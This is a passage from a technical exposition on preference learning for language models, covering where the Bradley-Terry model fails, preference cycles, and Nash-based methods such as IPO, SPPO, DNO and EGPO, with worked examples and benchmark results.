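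The choice of curve hardly matters in this range. Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal distribution in place of the sigmoid, also gives 69%. The curves differ more when preferences are nearly certain. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%. If labellers answer a tenth of the comparisons at random and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry scores, the same 90% rates imply that A beats C only 94.7% of the time.

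The assumption that each response has a single score fails more easily. Suppose B is a copy of A with a spelling mistake, and C is a very different response. The mistake is the only difference between A and B, so 90% of people choose A. They split evenly between B and C. Correcting the spelling changes few people's minds about that choice, so A beats C only 52% of the time. These preferences are reasonable and contain no cycle, but the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit them. A 90% win rate puts A's score 2.2 above B's. B and C tie, so their scores are equal, and A should beat C 90% of the time too.

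When preferences form a cycle, no scores can even get the order right. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. The table shows the true rate in each case, then the prediction of a model fitted in this way.

| Case | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log odds |
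|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent scores | 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 69% → 69% | 0 |
| Spelling mistake | 90% → 77% | 50% → 37% | 52% → 65% | 2.1 |
| Cycle | 70% → 50% | 70% → 50% | 30% → 50% | 2.5 |

The last column comes from Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They add the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log odds is the difference between two scores, so the scores cancel and the sum is zero. They also prove that if the sum is zero for practically every three responses, there are scores that fit the model. The spelling example contains no cycle, but it violates this condition almost as badly as the cycle does.

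Let $I$ be the average square of this sum over randomly drawn triples. With unlimited model capacity and data, the loss still exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount between

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,I \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{24}\,I,$$

where the lower bound requires all true and predicted probabilities to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. For the cycle in the table, with each response drawn independently, the bounds are about 0.02 and 0.06, and the actual excess is 0.055. A larger network can learn better scores, but it cannot remove this part of the error.

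Some datasets fit the model by construction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry scores exist whenever winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. SPIN meets this condition because it always labels the dataset's response the winner and the policy's response the loser. Its scores are consistent, but they measure how typical a response is of the dataset, not how much people would like it. For data that don't fit the model, the paper also shows that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

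### Pooling labellers who disagree

The model can accommodate one kind of disagreement between labellers, which is random noise around a common opinion. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions under which many labellers produce Bradley-Terry preferences. Each response has a true value that everyone shares, every labeller adds a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution.

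When labellers have different values, their pooled preferences may not fit any Bradley-Terry model, even if each labeller's preferences fit one of their own. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the 1780s, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies it to reward models and DPO.

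A language model that supplies labels may also behave like a group of people with different preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains the apparent cycles in a single model's preferences as a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent.

Pooling can also hide a minority's preference without creating a cycle. If 70% of people always prefer A to B and 30% always prefer B to A, the labels look the same as if everyone preferred A 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly, with a score gap of 0.85. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800. If the reference policy wrote the two equally often, the optimal policy writes B, the minority's choice, about once for every 4,800 times it writes A.

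Dong, Yu and Poupart argue that a reward model with richer features can perform worse. A coarse representation hides preference cycles among responses it treats as identical, and a finer one exposes those cycles. In their experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But cycles alone cannot explain why the error rose beyond that point, because in their setup a finer representation can express every reward that a coarser one can, so the best achievable fit never gets worse. The rise more likely comes from imperfect fitting.

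### How often people's preferences run in cycles

The classic evidence about individuals comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 asked people to choose between specially constructed gambles. In an invented example, gamble A offers a 30% chance of $5.00, B a 35% chance of $4.75 and C a 40% chance of $4.50. Someone who ignores a difference of five percentage points picks the larger prize, choosing A over B and B over C. But A and C differ by ten points, which is too much to ignore, so the same person chooses C over A. Tversky reported that some of his participants violated transitivity systematically.

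Psychologists still dispute what Tversky's data show. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to his statistical analysis, which did not allow for participants having different true orders. A person whose ranking changes between sittings can also produce a cycle in the totals without ever holding a cyclic preference, like the three voters above. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of cycles was lacking. According to *Risky decision making*, several later experiments, including Birnbaum and Gutierrez's, failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

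However, Ranyard and Taylor note in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* summarises work by Butler and Pogrebna, who used gambles based on a paradox of probability, in which each gamble in a cycle is more likely than not to pay more than the next. They concluded that the cycles in people's choices reflected real preferences rather than noise.

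Two studies of motivation measured how often people's comparisons are intransitive. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 people compared statements about their motives, and 8% of 2,223 sets of three comparisons were intransitive. About a third of the participants produced at least one such set. When they ordered ages, heights and weights, which have a correct order, 2.6% of sets were intransitive, so slips could account for perhaps a third of the 8%. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, the average rate among 94 students was 4%, and about 60% of them had no violations. With "equally important" as a permitted answer, purely random responses would violate transitivity 52% of the time, far more often than the responses in either study did.

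Violations of the assumed preference strengths seem more common than cycles. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found little evidence against a weak form of transitivity but plentiful evidence against a strong form. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, the weak form requires A to beat C at least half the time. The strong form requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong form, which the spelling example violates.

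These studies concern gambles and motives, and comparable figures for people judging language models' responses are hard to find. A cycle needs three comparisons among three responses, but preference datasets usually put each response in only one pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from UltraFeedback by switching the criterion from pair to pair, for example from honesty to helpfulness. This illustrates how cycles can arise but does not measure how often people produce them. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but measured cycles only in the judgements of language models, at rates of 4.7% to 15.3%.

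### When one response always wins

In 2023, Azar and colleagues, who proposed the IPO loss, pointed out a different weakness of DPO. This weakness can arise with only two responses, even when preferences are perfectly consistent.

If people prefer one response with probability $p$, the best-fitting score gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100% the gap is infinite, because widening it always lowers the loss. DPO's optimal policy shifts the reference policy's log odds between the two responses by the gap divided by β. An infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however large β is and however likely that response was under the reference policy.

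True unanimity may be rare, but most pairs in the training data get only one label, so a 70% preference looks the same as a certain one. A policy with enough capacity to fit every pair separately will keep widening the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses. *BPO* (2025), a later paper on DPO's loss, describes the result as overfitting. A reward model trained on the same labels also has its optimum at infinite score gaps. But if it generalises across pairs instead of memorising them, its scores stay finite, and RLHF can weigh them against the KL penalty.

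In an actual run, the gap never becomes infinite, because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the gap widens. The learning rate and the number of updates therefore limit how far the policy moves, a limit that β was supposed to set.

Iterative training often makes every label deterministic. A reward model that scores two responses 0.7 and 0.6 will rank them in the same order every time, and DPO receives only the order. Soft labels, such as those in DP3O, and IPO's squared error both give the margin a finite target, so training doesn't push it to grow without limit.

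### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton defend training reward models this way, but they play down the importance of the Bradley-Terry form. They argue that if the purpose of a reward model is to identify good responses, it only has to rank them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true scores would do. They call this property *order consistency* and show that both the Bradley-Terry loss and a simpler method have it. The simpler method trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won and uses its output as the score. They report that the classifier is an effective alternative, based on more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets.

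The argument applies to choosing the best of several responses. It also applies to the standard way of forming pairs in iterative DPO, since the highest- and lowest-scoring responses stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores.

It does not cover the RLHF objective, which averages rewards and so depends on their size as well as their order. Suppose one policy always writes a middling response, while another writes the best response half the time and the worst response the other half. If the worst, middling and best responses have rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2, the first policy averages 1.5 and the second averages 1. If the middling response's reward is only 0.5, the ranking of the responses is unchanged, but the second policy now has the higher average. The size of the rewards also changes the effects of the KL penalty and of a length penalty subtracted from the score, as well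 as the soft labels in DP3O.

Order consistency also assumes that a correct order exists. In the 70% cycle, any ranking puts at least one pair in three the wrong way round, so it can agree with at most 57% of labels, whereas a model that predicts each pair separately could agree with 70%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) defends the Bradley-Terry model on more practical grounds, treating it as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic. Its reward-model pipeline looks for inconsistent groups of labels, and corrects or gives less weight to those that contradict a trusted reward model. Labels produced by people and language models together reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it may also remove a legitimate minority opinion when the inconsistency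 comes from people with different values.

### Misspecified policies and average welfare

DPO can go wrong even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops the assumption that a policy can represent every distribution over responses. It shows that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the policy can express, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

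Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the first lowers that of the second. The policy starts at θ = 0, with equal probabilities and an average reward of 1. If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, the first should win 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, and at β = 1 DPO fits this by setting θ to about 1. The probability of the second response, the best of the three, then falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls to about 0.85. The RLHF objective would move θ in the opposite direction.

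A language model has billions of parameters and will rarely be this constrained, but it still has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and training on one response always affects others. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the implicit reward can move outside the set the policy can express. They report that AuxDPO agrees with held-out human preferences better than DPO does.

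In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far a policy trained on the pooled choices of users with different values can fall below the highest possible average utility. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(k\,\Delta u)$, where $\Delta u$ is the difference in utility and $k$ measures how sharply choices follow it. (They write β for $k$, which is unrelated to DPO's penalty.)

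Comparisons lose information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Let $k = 5$, and suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses B 62% of the time, so each response wins about half of the comparisons, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08.

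When each person supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to stay within a smaller factor of the best average utility than

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $k = 5$. A policy that aims for a Nash equilibrium achieves this bound, also when it must stay close to a reference policy. For RLHF and DPO the worst case is larger. Without a limit on divergence from the reference policy, it can be at most the square of this factor, about 6.4. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $k$.

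The exponential case depends on a dataset in which nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the reference policy hardly ever writes. The scores of two other responses then depend on how each fares against the popular one. A tiny minority that loves one of the two can lift its score above the other's, even if the other has a much higher average utility. The limit on divergence stops the policy from learning to write the popular response, and training picks the worse of the other two. These worst cases don't show how much welfare an ordinary training run loses.

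### Refitting the model in every round

If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, a new round would only improve the estimates. If it fits badly, the fitted scores can change whenever the mix of pairs changes. Suppose the 70% cycle had ten times as many comparisons of A and B as of each of the other two pairs. The fitted scores would then put A over B at 67%, close to the true 70%, but they would also put A over C at 59%, although C actually wins 70% of the time. The mix of pairs can change as the policy's output changes between rounds, so the scores can change even if nobody's preferences have.

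Whether preference labels can form a cycle depends on where they come from. A reward model gives each response a single score, so its labels never form one. It replaces any cycles in people's preferences with a ranking, and if the model stays fixed, the same ranking errors affect every round. People and comparison models can produce cyclic labels. A policy trained on those may favour A in one round, C in the next because C beats A, and then B because B beats C.

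Dong, Yu and Poupart prove that repeated updates do not necessarily reduce the errors from coarse features or from cycles. In their model, training settles only when every response the policy still writes has the same reward. A policy that always wrote the single best response would meet this condition, although they call the outcome degenerate. Their update also has no fixed reference policy. With one, training can settle while rewards still differ, because the penalty for moving away from the reference offsets the differences.

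Fresh sampling may also reduce the danger that Gölz and colleagues describe. Their exponential result requires pairs that differ greatly from what the reference policy generates. When each round samples pairs from the latest policy and also uses that policy as the reference, this mismatch disappears. For that case they have only the weaker lower bound, and the worst case remains open.

Updating the reference model each round amplifies mild preferences. The learned rewards add up over the rounds, so a moderate majority gradually comes to affect the policy as much as a unanimous one.

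## Methods that do without the Bradley-Terry model

Several methods replace DPO's Bradley-Terry scores with a response's win rate against an opponent, which is defined whether or not preferences follow from scores. These methods differ mainly in the opponent, which can be a fixed set of responses or the policy itself as it changes from round to round.

### IPO and the fixed opponent

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a fixed opponent. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the objective

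$$\max_\pi\; P(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses and $P(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\mu$. This is the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward. Its optimum is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{p/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $p$ is the response's win rate against $\mu$. No win rate exceeds 1, so the shift stays finite even if everyone agrees.

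As in DPO, comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the normalising sum. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $h_\theta$ is again the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy. The 2 appears because each pair enters the derivation twice. With the winner first, the target for the gap is $1/\beta$, and with the loser first it is 0. The gap that best fits both lies halfway.

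A single target for every pair can still represent preferences of different strengths, because conflicting labels average out. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the target for the gap between A's and B's log ratios is $+1/(2\beta)$ for 70% of the labels and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the other 30%. The squared error is smallest at the mean of these targets, $0.2/\beta$. The table compares the best-fitting gaps at β = 0.1.

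| Share preferring A to B | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

When every label for a pair of responses agrees, DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' log-probability ratios, measured against the reference model. IPO's squared error pulls this gap back once it passes 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. The same β also constrains the policy much more tightly under IPO, so comparing the two losses at equal β is not very informative.

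IPO changes how far the policy moves more than it changes which responses come out ahead. Suppose the two responses in each pair come independently from $\mu$. Setting the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big] = P(y \succ \mu).$$

The left side rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher win rate gets the higher score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, DPO and IPO therefore rank responses in the same order, even when preferences form a cycle.

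Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with two to four possible responses. They report that in one problem DPO favoured a response that beat one rival 99% of the time, while IPO favoured a response that beat each of the others 75% of the time. The equation above implies that both losses should favour the response IPO chose if every pair is equally common, so the difference presumably came from sampling or optimisation.

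### The Nash policy

A response that beats a fixed set of responses can still lose to others. In the cycle from the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the dataset consists mostly of B, IPO favours A, which loses to C.

The alternative is to let the opponent be any policy at all. This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the second player's is $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. A Nash policy solves

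$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The game is the same for both players, so von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. That policy may have to choose randomly among several responses.

In the cycle, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of writing A, B and C. Against an opponent who always writes A, the policy wins $0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c$ of the time, which is at least half only if $c \ge b$. The condition is $a \ge c$ against an opponent who always writes B, and $b \ge a$ against one who always writes C. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the Nash policy writes each response a third of the time. Any policy that always writes the same response loses to one of the other two responses 70% of the time.

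Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this game to language models. Their method starts with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates how likely people are to prefer the first. They expect such a model to stay useful for more rounds than a reward model, because the probability that one response beats another does not depend on the mix of responses in the training data. Like a reward model, though, a preference model trained on limited data will be less accurate on responses unlike those in that data.

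They also argue that the Nash policy better reflects a divided population. Suppose 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C and 35% prefer C to B, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison scores A slightly above the others, so a policy that only maximises reward always writes A. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, that policy would switch entirely to B. The Nash policy writes A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time, and a small change in the groups' sizes changes these figures only slightly.

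The usual penalty weakens this contrast. If the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, the optimal RLHF policy at β = 0.1 produces A 45% of the time, C 32% and B 23%.

Munos and colleagues add the penalty to the game as well. Each player pays β times the divergence of their policy from the reference policy, and the resulting game has exactly one Nash policy. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta\big),$$

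which is IPO's optimum with the fixed opponent replaced by the policy itself.

To find it, they propose Nash-MD, based on an optimisation method called mirror descent. With step size $\eta$, each update does two things:

1. It mixes the current policy with the reference policy, $\pi^{\text{mix}}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$.
2. It raises the probability of responses that beat the mixture, $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi^{\text{mix}}_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi^{\text{mix}}_t)\big)$.

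With a suitable step-size schedule, the divergence from the Nash policy after $T$ exact updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 8,000 updates.

In the summarisation experiments, Google's PaLM 2 Large judged the results. A policy trained by self-play, in which the current policy is the opponent, beat the SFT model 98% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the SFT model did so 94% of the time and lost 79% of its comparisons with the self-play policy. These results favour a moving opponent, but some of the gap must have another cause, because the policy trained specifically to beat the SFT model should have been the best at doing so. Possible causes include less successful optimisation and a mismatch between PaLM 2 and the preference model used in training.

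The best policy was trained against a mixture that was mostly the current policy. It beat the policy trained by self-play 59% of the time and an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiments illustrate the method but do not establish that it is better than RLHF, partly because the RLHF baseline learned from a different kind of model.

### The self-play update and SPPO

The simplest self-play method uses the current policy as both opponent and reference. Each round then maximises $P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$. This is once more the RLHF objective, with $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ as the reward, so the solution is

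$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi_t\mid x)/\beta\big).$$

Each response's probability grows with the exponential of its win rate against the current policy. At β = 0.2, the ratio of the probability of a response that wins 58% of the time to that of one that wins 42% grows by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights.

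A language model can't apply the rule directly, because $Z_t(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn the rule into a regression and call the method SPPO. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi_t\mid x)}{\beta} - \log Z_t(x).$$

They replace $\log Z_t(x)$ with $1/(2\beta)$ and train the policy to match the right-hand side:

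$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t\mid x) - \frac12\Big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the response's average win rate against several sampled responses, including itself. A response that wins exactly half the time keeps its probability, and one that wins more often becomes more likely. The constant is exact only if every response has the same win rate, and otherwise it is too small.

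If there are only two samples and one is certain to beat the other, the winner's estimated win rate is 75%, because it ties with itself and beats the other, and the loser's is 25%. Their targets are $+1/(4\beta)$ and $-1/(4\beta)$, which puts them $1/(2\beta)$ apart, as in IPO. But SPPO has a target for each response, while IPO has one only for the gap, so SPPO penalises a fall in the winner's probability, which DPO and IPO allow.

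The targets mattered less in the actual runs, because Wu and colleagues set β to 0.001 (they write this as η = 1,000). A response with a 70% win rate then has a target of 200, which means its probability should grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. If its log probability starts at −150, it can gain at most 150, so it cannot reach the target. Training stops long before responses get near their targets, and until then the loss pushes each response's probability up or down with a nearly constant force proportional to its win rate minus one half. Wu and colleagues note that this is closely connected to policy-gradient reinforcement learning. At such a small β, the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves, much as they do when DPO trains on deterministic labels.

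*S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the preference margin by how similar the winner and loser are in meaning.

### Direct Nash Optimization and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same update but compares two responses at a time, so $Z_t(x)$ cancels and needs no approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two responses' win rates against the current policy. The loss is the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference and $\sigma(\Delta)$ as a soft label, which makes it the cross-entropy between $\sigma(\Delta)$ and the preference probability implied by the policy being trained.

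The practical version differs considerably from this. Estimating win rates takes many comparisons, so GPT-4 instead gives each response a numerical score. Training keeps only the pairs with a large difference in score and treats the higher-scoring response as certain to win. This certainty is hard to justify from the exact loss, because two win rates can differ by at most 1, which limits the target to $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, unless the win rates are first rescaled. The resulting procedure is iterative DPO on pairs with well-separated scores, with responses from GPT-4 among the candidates.

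Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented the practical version and concluded that it does not inherit the theoretical guarantees. They also tested its parts, using GPT-4o as the teacher. Removing the teacher's responses, dropping pairs from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs in which the teacher's response won each lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1 points. Each result comes from a single run, but the choice of pairs seems to matter a good deal.

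*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), or INPO, follows the game formulation more closely. In each round the current policy writes pairs of responses, a preference model picks the winners, and training minimises a squared loss like IPO's. The log ratios compare the new policy with a mixture of the current policy and the original reference, so regularisation towards the starting model persists across rounds. The method avoids estimating win rates because both responses come from the current policy, so a single comparison gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of how each one does against that policy.

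The same reasoning applies to online IPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that IPO with responses sampled from the current policy amounts to self-play and approximates the Nash policy. The online runs in Tang and colleagues' comparison used the IPO loss, so they were self-play in this sense.

He and colleagues describe iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO as one scheme, with a refreshed reference policy and three different losses.

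### Convergence on average and in the last round

The classical guarantee for multiplicative weights covers a mixture of the policies from all rounds, which picks one of them at random for each response. It does not cover the last policy, which is the one people normally use. The cycle shows why. Suppose the self-play update, with β = 0.2, starts from a policy that writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each.

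| | Before | Win rate against this policy | After self-play update | After extragradient update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 58.1% | 52.5% |
| B | 20% | 42% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| C | 20% | 58% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
| Best opponent's win rate | 58.0% | | 59.0% | 57.4% |

C becomes more likely because it beats A, the most common response. B becomes less likely because A beats it, even though B is the only response that beats C. The updated policy beats the old one 51% of the time, yet an opponent who always writes C now wins 59% of comparisons instead of 58%. A policy can therefore improve on the previous round while moving away from the Nash policy. As C becomes common, B recovers, and then A does. The policy circles the point where each response has probability one third, and its average over the rounds approaches that point.

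Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy's exploitability, which measures how badly it can lose to the best opponent, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The proof assumes that the model can represent every exact update. In their experiments, they ran three rounds and reported results for each round's policy separately. Keeping all three models to form the average policy would be easy, but the bound is almost uninformative after three rounds because $1/\sqrt{3}$ is 0.58 and exploitability never exceeds 1.

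A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy damps the circling. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove that the successive policies in self-play with online IPO converge if the penalty's weight, β, is large enough relative to certain properties of the model. Below that threshold, training may be unstable. But a large β also keeps the policy close to where it started, which can limit what training achieves.

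Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) changes the update instead. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, first compute a trial policy and then update the original policy against it:

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)},$$
$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2})}.$$

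The trial step estimates the next policy. The table's last column shows the result without the pull towards the reference policy and with $\eta = 5$, which corresponds to β = 0.2 in the self-play update. The trial policy already gives C more probability, so B does better against it and loses less probability in the update. The best opponent's win rate falls to 57.4%.

With exact updates and a suitable step size, each update multiplies the latest policy's distance from the regularised Nash policy by about $1-\eta\beta$. Noise in the estimated win rates leaves some error but does not slow convergence. In theory, most of these methods solve a whole optimisation problem in each round, which none can do exactly with a neural network. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by rewriting each half-step as a gradient step on a version of the online IPO loss. Tiapkin and colleagues object that the two steps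 are equivalent only if responses are sampled uniformly from everything the model could write, which is impractical for sentences. In Zhou and colleagues' language-model experiments, EGPO beat the baselines under the same preferences it trained on.

Tiapkin and colleagues propose a proximal-point method, which adds a second anchor. An inner loop of self-play penalises the policy for moving away from the original reference policy and, separately, from the policy of the previous outer step. The second penalty damps the updates enough for the inner loop to converge, whatever the value of β. The new policy then becomes the second anchor, and the process repeats. The original β still determines the policy the method finally reaches, because the second penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. In the practical version, called Nash Prox, the second anchor is a running average of the model's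 weights. Tiapkin and colleagues describe its results in language-model training as competitive.

A method that converges in the last round may still fail to find good responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard iterative methods for the regularised game can accumulate losses that grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, because sampling from the current policy may explore too little. Xie and colleagues found the same weakness in online DPO, so dropping the Bradley-Terry model does not remove it.

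### Preference models that can represent cycles

These methods can respond to cyclic preferences only if the labeller can represent them. Pairwise models such as PairRM can represent them, but they need a separate evaluation for every pair, and the result may depend on the order of the two responses.

The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, if response $i$ has the vector $(a_i, b_i)$, the log odds of $i$ beating $j$ are

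$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the two probabilities add up to one. If every $b$ is 1, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Placing A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.99 represents the 70% cycle. Each response then has log odds of 0.85 against the next one around the circle, which is a probability of 70%.

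Larger vectors combine several such planes, and the model weights the planes according to the prompt. With enough dimensions, the vectors can represent any set of pairwise preferences among a given number of responses. The language model still processes each response only once, as a reward model does.

On test sets built to contain cycles, the General Preference Model was nearly perfect, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. This confirms that training can find such vectors, although no model that gives each response a single score could have succeeded on those tests. The General Preference Model also did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary preference pairs. That result is more relevant to practice, but the improvement could come from the greater flexibility of a vector rather than from modelling cycles. The researchers combined their model with SPPO and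 with their own policy loss, and say that it "may improve" alignment over reward-based methods on AlpacaEval 2.

### Benchmark results

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, mostly from 2024. All the starting models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Starting model | Labeller | Rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 3 | 17.1 | 28.5 |
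| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | 22.9 | 38.8 |
| Practical DNO | Orca-2.5 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 7 | 33 |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, SFT version | Open pairwise model | – | – | 42.6 |
| Practical DNO, reimplemented | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | 3 | 31.7 | 45.3 |
| Practical DNO, reimplemented | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o | 3 | 6.8 | 18.4 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the last two are win rates against GPT-4o, judged by GPT-4o, while the SPPO and original DNO results are against GPT-4 Turbo. The DNO runs also trained on responses from a much stronger model. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the labeller and teacher with large open-weight models, the gain was 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral.

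### Where the gains come from

The SPPO experiment on Mistral is the most informative because Wu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO with the same prompts and labeller.

| Loss | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
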